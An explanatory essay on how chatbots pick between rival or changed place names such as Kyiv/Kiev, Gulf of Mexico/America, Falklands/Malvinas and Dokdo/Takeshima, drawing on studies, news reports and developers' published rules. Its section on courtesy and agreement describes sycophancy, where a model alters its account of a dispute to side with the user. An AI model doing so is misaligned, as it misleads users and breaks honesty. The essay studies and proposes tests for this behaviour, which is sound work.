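The change from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" in English largely succeeded, but it took almost three decades. Ukraine's government adopted "Kyiv" in 1995. The US Board on Geographic Names accepted it as one of the standard forms in 2006. After Russia's 2014 invasion of Crimea and eastern Ukraine, many Western news outlets began to switch, according to NHPR's *Kyiv or Kiev?* (2022)

The Ukrainian campaign #KyivNotKiev started in 2018. Oksana Horbach's organisation ran it for the foreign ministry. Her team picked ten of the world's busiest airports and ten of the most popular media outlets, wrote a public post to each asking it to change the spelling, and called on Ukrainians everywhere to join in. Horbach told The World, an American public radio programme, that this worked better than press releases and diplomatic letters.

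On 11 June 2019 the US board made "Kyiv" the only standard name for federal use. AP adopted it later that year, citing the Ukrainian government's preference, growing use by governments and the media, and the association of "Kiev" with rule by Russia and the Soviet Union. AP still writes Rome, Moscow and Warsaw rather than the local names, so it treated Kyiv as a special case because of that association.

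Official decisions to change a name didn't immediately make the new name more common in everyday text. In August 2020, a contributor to the mailing list for the time zone database that most computers use reported about 48 million Google results for "Kyiv" and 108 million for "Kiev". In the same thread, GAWollman (2020) checked Google's counts of words in books and found "Kyiv" gaining but still behind, as "Mumbai" was behind "Bombay". But "Beijing" had overtaken "Peking" by about 1980. Google's result counts are rough, but a British search in March 2022 returned nearly equal numbers, 98 million for "Kyiv" and 97 million for "Kiev".

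Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 changed how English-language media named Ukraine's capital. *The Pronunciation of the Capital of Ukraine in English-Speaking Media* (Bikelienė, 2023) compares what speakers said in 307 recordings from broadcasters and online channels with the accompanying text.

| Period | Recordings | "Kyiv" in writing | "Kyiv" in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 23 February 2022 | 72 | 25.4% | 9.7% |
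| 24 February to April 2022 | 83 | 63.9% | 56.6% |
| May to November 2022 | 77 | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| January to April 2023 | 75 | 76% | 78.7% |

The article prints "Kiev" beside the 76%, but its next sentence shows that this should be "Kyiv". The samples are small, and some of the text comes from automatic subtitles, which turned the city's name into "cave", "key" and "keep". But the jump in early 2022 is too large for those problems to explain.

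Most new text uses "Kyiv", and for a language model this is the important difference from the Gulf. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "Kyiv" has 10% of one million older mentions and 90% of the newer ones. The two names are tied once there are also one million newer mentions, and after that "Kyiv" leads. Coverage of a years-long war could supply that many quickly. "Gulf of America" would never catch up with only 20% of the newer mentions.

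An old spelling can persist in software after newsrooms have dropped it. Early in the war Intento, a translation-technology company that supported the Ukrainian campaign, used several commercial programs to translate "Russia attacked Ukraine, Kyiv under siege" into Ukrainian and Russian and then back into English. Only Google's wrote "Kyiv" both times. Amazon's and two others wrote "Kyiv" when translating from Ukrainian and "Kiev" when translating from Russian, and the rest always wrote "Kiev". These were translation programs from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

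The spelling also came to indicate where a text was from. *A Special Operation* (2022), a comparison of war coverage in Western, Russian and Chinese media, found "Kyiv" among the words most characteristic of the Western outlets. A model should therefore be more likely to write "Kyiv" when continuing text that resembles a Western news report than text that resembles a Russian state broadcaster's.

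"Kiev" survives in fixed phrases. AP kept it in "chicken Kiev", the dish, and in "Kievan Rus", the medieval state. In training text, "Kiev" would still be much more common than "Kyiv" after the word "chicken", even once "Kyiv" had become the default name for the city. These phrases change separately from the city's name. By March 2022 some British supermarkets were selling "chicken Kyiv". A developer's rule that replaced every "Kiev" with "Kyiv" would ignore these differences and also alter historical quotations.

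### Wikipedia's share in the default

English Wikipedia is a small part of the available text. In the collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, it has 4.3 billion tokens, while one collection of web pages has 600 billion. Its influence is probably greater than its size suggests, because other sites copy its articles and developers often deliberately include it for its quality. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, also found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal texts with few spelling errors and tend to give those texts' version, especially the larger models. The researchers think this happens because models learn to rely on features associated with texts that agree with most of the data. But US federal documents, which use "Gulf of America", are also formal, so the preference for formality can support either name.

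Under Wikipedia's rule on common names, editors should title an article with the name that independent, reliable English-language sources use most, even if another name is official. If a subject's name has changed, editors give extra weight to sources published after the change. Pretraining, by contrast, can give a sentence from 1990 as much weight as one from 2026. Editors renamed the article "Kiev" to "Kyiv" under this rule in September 2020, when "Kiev" was still more than twice as common across the whole web, according to rough counts.

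Trump's order on Lake Ontario tested the rule on 27 August 2026, the day he signed it. Gizmodo reported that his supporters repeatedly tried to change the article's name to "Lake America", and that one argued on its discussion page that the name had officially changed. On Wikipedia, however, official status matters mainly if it changes what reliable sources write. Most participants wanted to mention the order and otherwise leave the article alone. By the time Gizmodo published its report, a section headed "Name" covered both the Wendat origin of "Ontario" and the order. The article on the Gulf had taken a similar form, with the older name as its title and "Gulf of America" in a paragraph about Trump's order.

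An article that explains the renaming to "Gulf of America" but otherwise uses "Gulf of Mexico" gives a model many more examples of the old name in use than of the new one. After training on enough such text, a model can explain the renaming correctly when a user asks about it and still write "Gulf of Mexico" in an answer about shrimp.

### Three causes of an older name, and how to tell them apart

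When a chatbot writes "Gulf of Mexico", a reader may suspect that it is out of date or that its developer has taken a side. There are three possible causes:

- The model's training text ended before the change.
- The training text covers the change, but common usage still favours the older name.
- Post-training taught the model to prefer the older name.

A tester can distinguish them by giving the same model several kinds of requests, with web search off so that retrieved pages don't supply the new name. One is a direct question about the fact, such as "What do US federal agencies call the gulf south of Louisiana?" Others are ordinary questions about storms and fishing, repeated often enough to estimate how frequently each name appears. The tester can also give the model the opening of a federal lease notice from late 2025 and ask it to continue. If the developer has published the base model,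 the tester can compare it with the post-trained version to see how much post-training changed the default name.

| Cause | Direct question | Storms and fishing | Lease notice | Base and post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ended too early | New name missing or denied | Older name | Older name | Both lack the new name |
| Common usage | Correct answer | Mostly older name | Mostly new name | Similar shares |
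| Trained preference | Correct answer | Older name, almost without exception | Older name more often than usage predicts | Clear difference |

The causes can overlap, and a difference that appears after post-training may not be deliberate. It could arise because raters prefer familiar wording or because the sample answers happen to use one name. The table can therefore indicate that a preference came from post-training without showing that anyone at the company chose it.

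Asking a model for its cutoff date is less reliable than asking the direct question. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models may give dates that are too early, and that several have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. A confident tone doesn't show that an answer is current either. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about 1,342 facts that change over time, such as who coaches a team. Methods that used a model's uncertainty to detect which facts had changed since its training scored 0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A detector trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95, but users of commercial chatbots don't have access to that activity. They can, however, ask models with different cutoffs the same questions, as the study did. If only the model with the earlier cutoff denies the new name,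 the cutoff is the likely cause.

The direct question can't replace the ordinary ones, because a model's answer to it can differ from what the model habitually writes. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that it was a different year, the models gave the new year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses shifted to match it in only 1.7% of cases. Names may behave similarly, so a model that correctly reports the federal name might still hardly ever use it.

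If a model with a June 2026 cutoff defaults to "Gulf of Mexico" and "Lake Ontario", the reasons are probably different. Its training text covers the Gulf's renaming, so defaulting to the older name suggests the influence of usage or post-training. The order on Lake Ontario came after the cutoff, so the model has no information about "Lake America" unless retrieval or a system prompt supplies it.

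If that model denies that the US government uses "Lake America", it makes a false statement. It can avoid the error by saying that it knows of no such name as of June 2026. Writing "Lake Ontario" in an answer about ferries is not an error, even if the model uses that name only because it has never encountered the other, because a lake can have two current names. A football club, by contrast, usually has one head coach at a time, so naming the previous one is wrong.

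## How the user's wording, the language and retrieved pages change the name

A model writes its default name for a place only if nothing in the conversation points to another one. A user may type "Gulf of America", ask in Spanish, or trigger a web search that returns a federal fishing notice. Each of these can affect the name because it becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the model has no separate step for looking up the name.

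Invented figures can show how these influences combine. In the earlier example, "Gulf of America" had a 20% share in ordinary text written after the renaming, which is a log-odds of −1.4. Suppose typing the new name in the question adds 3 to the log-odds, and retrieved pages with the older name subtract 2.

| Text in front of the model | Log-odds of new name | Probability of new name |
|---|---|---|
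| Question with neither name | −1.4 | 20% |
| Question with "Gulf of America" | +1.6 | 83% |
| The same question plus pages with "Gulf of Mexico" | −0.4 | 40% |

In a real model, the influences interact instead of adding up. But even a developer that wrote no rule about the Gulf should expect its model to use both "Gulf of Mexico" and "Gulf of America".

### Echoing the user's name

Echoing means repeating the name the user chose. If someone asks "What fish live in the Gulf of America?", the reply will probably contain "Gulf of America" too.

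Chatbots repeat the name a user chose partly because language models give a higher score to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this tendency contextual entrainment. The name also indicates what kind of text the model is continuing. People who answer a question mostly use the questioner's words for its subject, so a model trained on human conversations learns to do the same. Post-training can strengthen the habit if the sample answers follow it or if raters prefer replies that use their own vocabulary.

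The best measurements of name repetition come from *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025). The researchers had Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, both open models, continue existing conversations, and compared the replies with what people had written at the same point. One measure was the reuse of proper nouns, which include place names. People scored 0.015, and a random baseline scored close to zero. Before post-training, the models scored 0.014 to 0.022, near the human score. After post-training, the Llama models scored 0.037 to 0.051 and the Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters scored 0.052 to 0.057, about two and a half to four times the human score.

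Two of the post-trained Gemma models introduced new words about as often as people did, so their extra repetition affected names in particular rather than words in general. But the measure covers all proper nouns, including the names of people and brands, and the conversations weren't about disputed places, so it doesn't show how often a model keeps a user's "Gulf of America" when its own default is "Gulf of Mexico".

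Newer models also tend to repeat names from the question. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. The tests took place in June 2026, and the models included GPT-5.3 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some questions were open, such as "Who invented the radio?", and others offered two candidates. A candidate named in the question appeared in the answer 84% to 91% of the time. The models presented one inventor as settled fact and left out all rivals in 11.2% of answers to open questions, compared with 3.1% of answers to questions with two candidates.

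These questions were about the candidates, so a good answer would mention them. In a question about fish, the name of the water is incidental, and the model could easily write "the Gulf" or switch to its default. The invention results therefore support the view that, in general, a name in the question tends to appear in the answer, but they don't measure how often this happens with place names.

### Courtesy and agreement

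Repeating the place name a user chose is usually polite. If someone asks for a ferry timetable for "Lake America", a reply that switches to "Lake Ontario" without explanation can come across as a correction, and a reader who knows only one of the names may be unsure whether they refer to the same lake. Switching can also cause mistakes when the names cover different areas. For example, a count of the reefs in the South China Sea is the wrong answer to a question about the West Philippine Sea, which is only part of it.

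Repeating the user's name for a place is a courtesy, but it becomes agreement when the reply also accepts a claim that came with the name. A model can answer "When can I see penguins in the Malvinas?" in the user's vocabulary without taking a position on who owns the islands. In "When will Britain give back the stolen Malvinas?", the words "stolen" and "give back" assume that Argentina is right, and a reply that speculates about a handover date without questioning them accepts that assumption. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with its user sycophancy.

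A tester can tell whether a model is only echoing the user's name for a place or also changing its account by asking the same question twice with different names and comparing the rest of the answers. If "Falklands" changes to "Malvinas" but both answers give the same dates for the penguin season, the echo is harmless. If one answer describes the islands as British and the other as occupied, the model has changed its account to suit the user.

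A prompt can contain a name the user didn't choose. If someone pastes in a Chevron report that says "Gulf of America" and asks for a summary, the name is Chevron's choice. Keeping it in the summary is faithful to the document. But the report stays in the context, so the model may use the name again when the user later asks about hurricanes.

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of which name the chatbot uses by default. Unless the image includes the question and everything before it, readers can't tell whether the model introduced "Gulf of America" or repeated it.

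### The Falklands in English and the Malvinas in Spanish

The Falkland Islands are in the South Atlantic, east of southern Argentina, and have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Britain has governed them since 1833, apart from ten weeks in 1982, when Argentina occupied them and the two countries fought a war. Argentina argues that it inherited the islands from Spain and that Britain took them by force. Britain bases its claim on its long administration and the islanders' wish to remain British.

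"Malvinas" comes from the French "Malouines", after the port of Saint-Malo, whose sailors went to the islands in the eighteenth century. The Spanish form is older than Argentina and is still the ordinary Spanish word. French speakers still use "Malouines", and using it doesn't imply support for the Argentine claim.

A chatbot asked a question in Spanish will probably answer in Spanish, and Spanish texts mostly call the Falkland Islands "Malvinas". A model trained on those texts would learn to use that name even if everyone who wrote them thought Britain should keep the islands. "Malvinas" is unusual in English, so its use in an English answer needs another explanation.

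| Language of the answer | "Falklands" or "Falkland" | "Malvinas" |
|---|---|---|
| English | Ordinary name | Unusual; often signals sympathy with Argentina's claim, unless the answer echoes the user or quotes someone |
| Spanish | Unusual; may signal sympathy with Britain's position, or come from an English source | Ordinary name |

Even in English, "Malvinas" isn't a certain signal, because the word could come from an Argentine newspaper that the chatbot retrieved or from a diplomatic text, such as the 2023 EU declaration that included the Spanish name. But an English answer about penguins that says only "Malvinas", with no such source and no hint from the user, departs from ordinary usage, and a reader could reasonably ask why.

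In Spanish, a model's name for the capital of the Falkland Islands is better evidence of whether it favours Argentina than its name for the islands. "Malvinas" is the usual Spanish name for the islands, so its use mostly reflects the language of the answer. Argentina renamed the capital, Stanley, "Puerto Argentino" during the 1982 occupation, and Argentine officials still use that name. Spanish writers who don't want to adopt it can write "Stanley" or "Puerto Stanley". To check for a preference, a tester should therefore ask in Spanish about flights or hotels in the capital.

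### Territorial claims in different languages

The language of a question can also change what a model claims about a place. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) presents an early large test of this, BorderLines, which has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list. A typical question asks whether a territory belongs to country A or country B. The model gets the question in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory.

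GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, picked the country in control of a disputed territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of the other claimants. For Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, it chose Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. It added in the Russian answer that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and in the Ukrainian answer that the annexation was illegal.

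These results are dated, since they come from a model released in March 2023. The instructions also required GPT-4 to choose one country every time, which made the two Crimea answers look further apart than their notes suggest. Telling GPT-4 who was speaking could also change its answers. When it had to begin its reply with "As a UN peacekeeper", in the language of the question, it picked Ukraine for Crimea in both languages, and the overall gap between languages narrowed from 13.7 percentage points to 6.9. When it had to begin as a citizen of the country whose language the question used, the gap widened to 20.3 points.

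BorderLines can't show which place name GPT-4 would have chosen, because every question already contained one. Li and colleagues translated the names with Google Translate and inserted them into a translated template, so the Spanish question about the Falklands contained whichever name the software produced. GPT-4 only had to pick a country. The dataset also leaves out disputes over water, so it doesn't cover the Gulf or the South China Sea itself.

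### Taiwan in Chinese and English

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models. In February 2026, Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions in both Chinese and English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty, didn't dodge the question, and avoided phrases that Ko associates with China's government, such as "province of China". The test therefore measures agreement with Taiwan's position, and a model that described the dispute without taking a side could fail it.

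Ko's main finding is that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between Chinese and English, but the paper's own table of scores supports a lower number. Twelve models scored differently in the two languages, and five had the same score in both. Of those five, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, and Llama 3.3 passed nine in each. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none in either language, which is still consistent.

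Seven models did worse in Chinese and five did worse in English, mostly by one or two questions out of ten. The largest difference was in DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suspects that the developer deliberately trained it to spread Beijing's views among foreign readers, but the evidence is thin. Ko's statistical test gives a p-value of 0.046 for this model, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it relies on an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. The exact version gives 0.125. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, did slightly better in English than in Chinese.

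The scoring also makes the results hard to apply to names. Under Ko's written rule, an answer fails if it contains one of the listed phrases, even in a true statement of Beijing's position such as "Beijing considers Taiwan a province of China". Ko found that Western models' failed answers in Chinese more often presented matters from the perspective of the People's Republic. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from models reporting Beijing's view more often in Chinese without adopting it.

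Ko raises one possible cause that directly concerns names. An international standard for country codes lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China", and airlines, hotels and shops copy the list into their websites. A model could pick up the phrase from millions of booking forms whose owners had no view on Taiwan's status. This is plausible but untested, since Ko didn't count the phrase in any training data.

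The Chinese questions were all in traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan, while the government in Beijing uses simplified ones. In BorderLines, GPT-4 gave the same answer about Taiwan in both scripts when it had plain instructions. When told to answer as a citizen or a UN peacekeeper, its answer was the People's Republic in simplified characters and Taiwan's government in traditional ones. A script can therefore hint at where a user comes from, and a test in only one script may miss part of the effect.

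### Inventors in twelve languages

The invention study is larger, with 75,896 coded answers in twelve languages. Guey and colleagues compared how often models mentioned a claimant when asked in his country's language and when asked in any other language.

| Claimant | Country's language | In that language | In other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
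| Alberto Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers, aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |

The Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer, while Popov appeared much more often in Russian than in other languages. Answer length can't explain the pattern. Longer answers mention more people, but answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average. Differences in script can't fully explain it either, because the effect was weaker but still present for claimants from countries that use the Latin alphabet, whose names look the same in all twelve languages.

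Guey and colleagues suspect that the training text in each language gives more prominence to its own heroes. As a rough check, they measured the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language, but article length explained little of the effect. The cause could still be news, schoolbooks or other national text, which they couldn't measure.

Place names differ from inventors because an answer about the radio can include both Popov and Marconi, while an answer about a hurricane normally needs one name for the water. The Gulf doesn't fit the table well either. Popov's name is less prominent internationally and appears more often when the question is in Russian. "Gulf of America" is also the less common name, but it comes from the US government and is in English, the language of most texts that use the older name. Asking in English should therefore do little to favor either name.

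### Large differences in newer models

The newest models still answer differently in different languages. A November 2026 HeadTopics article, *AI 위안부 질문, 일본어로 물으면 강제동원 인정 비율 56.3%로 하락*, describes a test of 27 models by Big Value, a South Korean data company. The company asked the models about Korean history, territory and culture in Korean, English, Chinese and Japanese, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare the answers with Korea's position.

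One question was whether Japan had forcibly mobilised the "comfort women", whom its army kept in sexual slavery during the Second World War. The answer was yes in 94.9% of Korean responses, 92.2% of English ones and 95.2% of Chinese ones, but in only 56.3% of Japanese ones. Another 40.7% of the Japanese responses gave no judgment, for instance because opinions differ on what counts as force. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra gave the same answer in all four languages, but Claude and Gemini models often gave a different one in Japanese.

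All four tests measure claims or credit, so they are only indirect evidence about names. They show that a model's account of a dispute can change with the language, and that a Spanish answer about the Falklands may differ from an English one in more than vocabulary. They don't show which names models use in passing, or whether names change when claims do. A model could write "Malvinas" in every Spanish answer and still describe British rule the same way it does in English.

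A better test for names would keep the language of the answer fixed. Guey and colleagues recommend this as their next step because their models nearly always answered in the language of the question, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. For the Falklands, a tester could ask about penguins in Spanish, without using "Falklands" or "Malvinas", and request an answer in English. If the answer says "Malvinas", the Spanish question has influenced the English wording. If it says "Falklands", the model probably uses "Malvinas" in Spanish answers just because it is writing in Spanish.

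### How names are copied from retrieved pages

A chatbot tends to repeat names from the pages it retrieves, just as it tends to repeat a name that the user typed. Copying is more likely in a summary, which has to stay close to its sources. The user's wording also affects the name indirectly, because it helps determine which pages the search finds.

A case from South Korea shows how this can go wrong. South Korea controls a group of small islets between it and Japan, which Koreans call Dokdo and Japan claims as Takeshima. In October 2025, users who searched for "Japanese territory" on Naver, South Korea's largest portal, got an AI summary that included the islets. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*, the summary read: "Japan's territory consists of Dokdo (Takeshima), the Northern Territories, and the Senkaku Islands."

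The summary's source was the website of Japan's foreign ministry. *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (Shin, 2025) reported that the summary mentioned Japan's territorial dispute with South Korea over the islets but presented Japan's position as fact. Seo Kyung-duk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University who campaigns on the issue, publicised the error after an internet user told him about it. Naver told The Asia Business Daily that it had acted quickly and would work to base its summaries on search results that fit the query better.

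In that sentence, the summary used Japan's name "Northern Territories" for islands that Russia governs as part of the Kurils, and Japan's name "Senkaku" for islands that China calls Diaoyu. It gave neither rival name. For the islets that South Korea controls, however, it put the Korean name first and the Japanese one in brackets. The Japanese ministry's own Korean-language brochure, *다케시마 문제에 관한 10개의 포인트*, instead uses "다케시마", the name Takeshima in Korean letters, in its headings.

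The summary adopted Japan's claim but not its preferred name for the islets. The model probably kept "Dokdo" despite the Japanese source because the name is so common in Korean text, whereas its default names for the other islands were weaker or matched the ministry's. If so, one sentence combined names from training with names from a source. A test that counted only "Dokdo" would have classified this answer as Korean-leaning, even though it assigned the islets to Japan.

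The search term probably contributed to the error. Japan's government uses the phrase "Japanese territory" to describe its claims, so its website is an obvious result. A search for "islets in the East Sea" might have brought up Korean pages with a different account of the islets. The language of the search also matters. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested GPT-4o models on territorial disputes and found that they answered more consistently when given documents in several languages than when given documents only in the language of the question.

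A chatbot can pick up a name for the Gulf in the same way. The US federal agencies that set fishing seasons in federal waters there have to write "Gulf of America", so a chatbot that looks up the dates for red snapper will tend to find pages with the new name. A search about a hurricane is likely to return news reports, most of which use "Gulf of Mexico". The subject of the question can affect which name appears in the retrieved pages even when the user doesn't mention the dispute.

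"Lake America" is useful for detecting copying, because a model whose training data ended in June 2026 can't have learned it as the new federal name. If such a model uses the name in an answer about ferries, repeating the question with web search off would help show whether the name came from a retrieved page. The test won't work on newer models trained on text from the autumn of 2026.

A model should copy a page's wording when it quotes the page or gives its title. The hurricane center's 2022 report on Ida uses "Gulf of Mexico", so changing the name to "Gulf of America" in a quotation would misquote it. Outside quotations and titles, the model has to use one name throughout, even if its sources use different ones. If it copies the name from whichever passage it is summarising, the name can change between two paragraphs, and a reader might think the storm crossed two gulfs.

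### Dokdo in translation

Translation software also has to choose between disputed names when it translates a text. In April 2026, Seo complained that Google Translate turned the Korean "독도" (Dokdo) into "竹島" (Takeshima) in Japanese. The Korea Herald's *Google Translate sparks backlash over Dokdo, kimchi translations* reported that he contrasted this with a Netflix variety show from the year before, whose Japanese subtitles kept the Korean name.

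Seo called Google's translation a clear error, but RBB TODAY's *「独島→竹島」「キムチ→泡菜」Google翻訳は適切か* (2026) pointed out that people in Japan generally use that name, "竹島" (Takeshima). Similarly, a translator would normally turn the English name "Falklands" into "Malvinas" in Spanish. The alternative in Japanese is "独島", which represents the Korean name. A reader in Japan who knows the dispute will understand it, but will probably also notice that the writer has chosen Korea's name.

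Which translation is better depends on what the sentence is for. A Japanese reader of a weather forecast will know from "竹島" where it will rain. But if a Korean minister says "Dokdo is Korean territory" in a speech, a Japanese version that uses "竹島" attributes to the minister a name that Korean officials avoid. The Netflix subtitles also recorded what people said, which is a good reason to keep their word. A program that translates a single word, as in Seo's screenshot, can't determine which kind of sentence the user has in mind.

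Seo similarly complained that Google translated kimchi into Chinese as "泡菜" (pao cai), a word for Chinese pickled vegetables. South Korea's government has recommended "辛奇" (xinqi) instead since 2021. Despite such a recommendation, a translation program that learns from text will keep using the more common word until Chinese speakers change their habits or the developer adds a rule.

*From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a method for making question-and-answer data based on school curricula, in which a language model checks each answer. The checking instructions require any answer that mentions Takeshima to use "Dokdo" as well, and any that mentions the Sea of Japan to include "East Sea". A model trained on such answers would learn to add the Korean name even if a Japanese user had written only "竹島" (Takeshima). The same instructions ask for natural wording in the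 language of the question and warn against wrongly carrying Korean terms into other languages. These requirements can conflict in a Japanese answer about seabirds, for example, because using only the ordinary Japanese name would break the rule about Dokdo.

### Names that depend on the user's country

Language is a poor guide to where someone is. A Spanish speaker may live in Miami or in Buenos Aires, and English speakers live on both sides of Lake Ontario. Some products therefore use location instead. Google Maps does so for the Gulf, and the flight tracker FlightRadar24 labels the islets "Dokdo" for users in South Korea and "Takeshima" for users in Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?*

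These maps and trackers are the clearest documented cases of names that change with the user's country. The chatbot studies varied the language of the question but not the user's country, so they can't show whether chatbots do the same. It could happen in two ways. A developer could put the user's country in the system prompt, with a rule about names. Or the search engine behind a chatbot could favour local pages, so that a user in Texas gets American government websites and a user in Toronto gets Canadian newspapers. In the second case, the names might differ by country without anyone having decided that they should.

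To find out whether the retrieved pages or the user's location changes the name, a tester could send the same question about ferries, in English, from both Rochester, New York, and Toronto, with web search on and then off. If the names differ only with search on, the retrieved pages are the likely cause. If they still differ with search off, the likely cause is the location itself, provided that the tester repeats the question often enough to rule out chance.

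The same person can also see one name for a place because of her location and another because of her language. A Japanese tourist in Seoul who opens the flight tracker sees "Dokdo". If she then enters the Korean name in Google Translate to find out what it means, she may get "竹島" (Takeshima), the translation Seo complained about.

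## What developers' rules and governments ask of a chatbot

Google Maps and FlightRadar24 follow rules for naming particular disputed places. Chatbot developers' published rules cover neutrality in general, so applying them to the Gulf takes some interpretation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". It tells the model to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it is quoting or citing a source. The model should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to it in the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how a model should handle false premises, which matters for a question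 that begins "Since Congress renamed the Gulf".

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. On political topics, the company wants Claude to be factually accurate, to earn the trust of people across the political spectrum, and to "adopt neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology where possible". Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults. Anthropic's November 2025 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a passage on even-handedness, but it mostly covers how to argue for a position on request.

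xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In July of that year, it told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app ask for a range of views when a user wants an opinion on a contested topic. They leave open whether Gemini should follow the rule that Google uses for its map labels.

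None of these passages mentions place names, but the companies may still have rules about them. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may leave out details, and Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues. A tester who finds that a model avoids "Gulf of America" therefore can't rule out an unpublished instruction by reading the published ones.

### Why "use neutral terms" doesn't settle the name

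A rule favouring neutral terms works well when one word is loaded and another isn't, as when "tax increase" replaces "tax grab". With rival names, each side regards its own name as the plain one. The developer or the model therefore has to choose a definition of "neutral" first, and four reasonable definitions give different results.

| Meaning of "neutral" | The Gulf | Lake Ontario | Ukraine's capital |
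|---|---|---|---|
| Most common name in current English | Gulf of Mexico | Lake Ontario | Kyiv |
| Official name | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Kyiv, in both Ukraine and the United States |
| Usual English name before the dispute | Gulf of Mexico | Lake Ontario | Kiev |
| Wording that avoids both names | the Gulf | the lake | the Ukrainian capital |

The first and third definitions give the same result for the Gulf, so "Gulf of Mexico" can seem neutral without further argument. They give different results for Kyiv, where keeping the name from before the dispute would mean keeping the Russian form. Avoiding both names is politically safe but not always clear.

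OpenAI's rule about proportion supports the first definition. An answer about the dispute itself can give more words to the majority's usage, but an answer about a hurricane normally has room for only one name. A model that wrote "Gulf of America" in one hurricane answer out of eight would roughly match the usage of large national outlets in August 2026, but each reader would see only one name. When an answer mentions the place only incidentally, the sensible reading of the rule is that the model should use the more common name every time.

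An example in the Model Spec comes closer to a naming rule. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, OpenAI's sample answer begins with "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" and gives the June Fourth Incident as another name. The example doesn't cover answers that mention the event only in passing, such as a biography of a Chinese painter.

For hard cases, Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response for the whole group, as if setting a policy. Of 1,000 people who ask which hurricanes have hit Louisiana, most presumably want to know about storms and would recognise "Gulf of Mexico" at once. Some supporters of the renaming will see the older name as a snub, but "Gulf of America" would draw complaints from opponents, who were much more numerous in the polls. No name will seem fair to all 1,000, and the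 words "where possible" in Anthropic's rule allow for that.

### How a written rule reaches an answer

A company's models may not follow the rules it publishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, not a description of current behaviour. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests of how well OpenAI's models meet that target.

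Developers teach a model to follow a rule mainly through post-training. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training examples. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the constitution is also used in ranking responses. To teach a rule about neutral wording, a developer could have a model write questions on political subjects and several answers to each. A person, or another model given the rule, would then rank the answers, and the developer would train the chatbot to produce more answers like the highest-ranked ones.

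In this process, a slight preference among graders can become a strong habit. Many developers first train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on graders' choices between pairs. Suppose two answers about Hurricane Ida are identical except that A has "Gulf of Mexico" and B has "Gulf of America", and that graders choose A with probability q. In the standard method, the reward model learns this difference in scores:

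score(A) − score(B) = ln [q ÷ (1 − q)]

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If the training reaches its optimum, the log-odds of A over B rise by

[score(A) − score(B)] ÷ β

With q at 60% and β at 0.1 (both invented), the difference in scores is 0.41 and the log-odds of the older name rise by 4.1. A model that previously wrote "Gulf of America" in 20% of such answers would then write it in about 0.4%. If graders preferred the new name by the same margin, its share would rise to about 94%. The real effect is probably smaller, because answers differ in many ways besides one name and developers usually stop training before the optimum. But the calculation shows how a rule that never mentions the Gulf could almost determine which name a model uses, depending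 on which one graders consider neutral.

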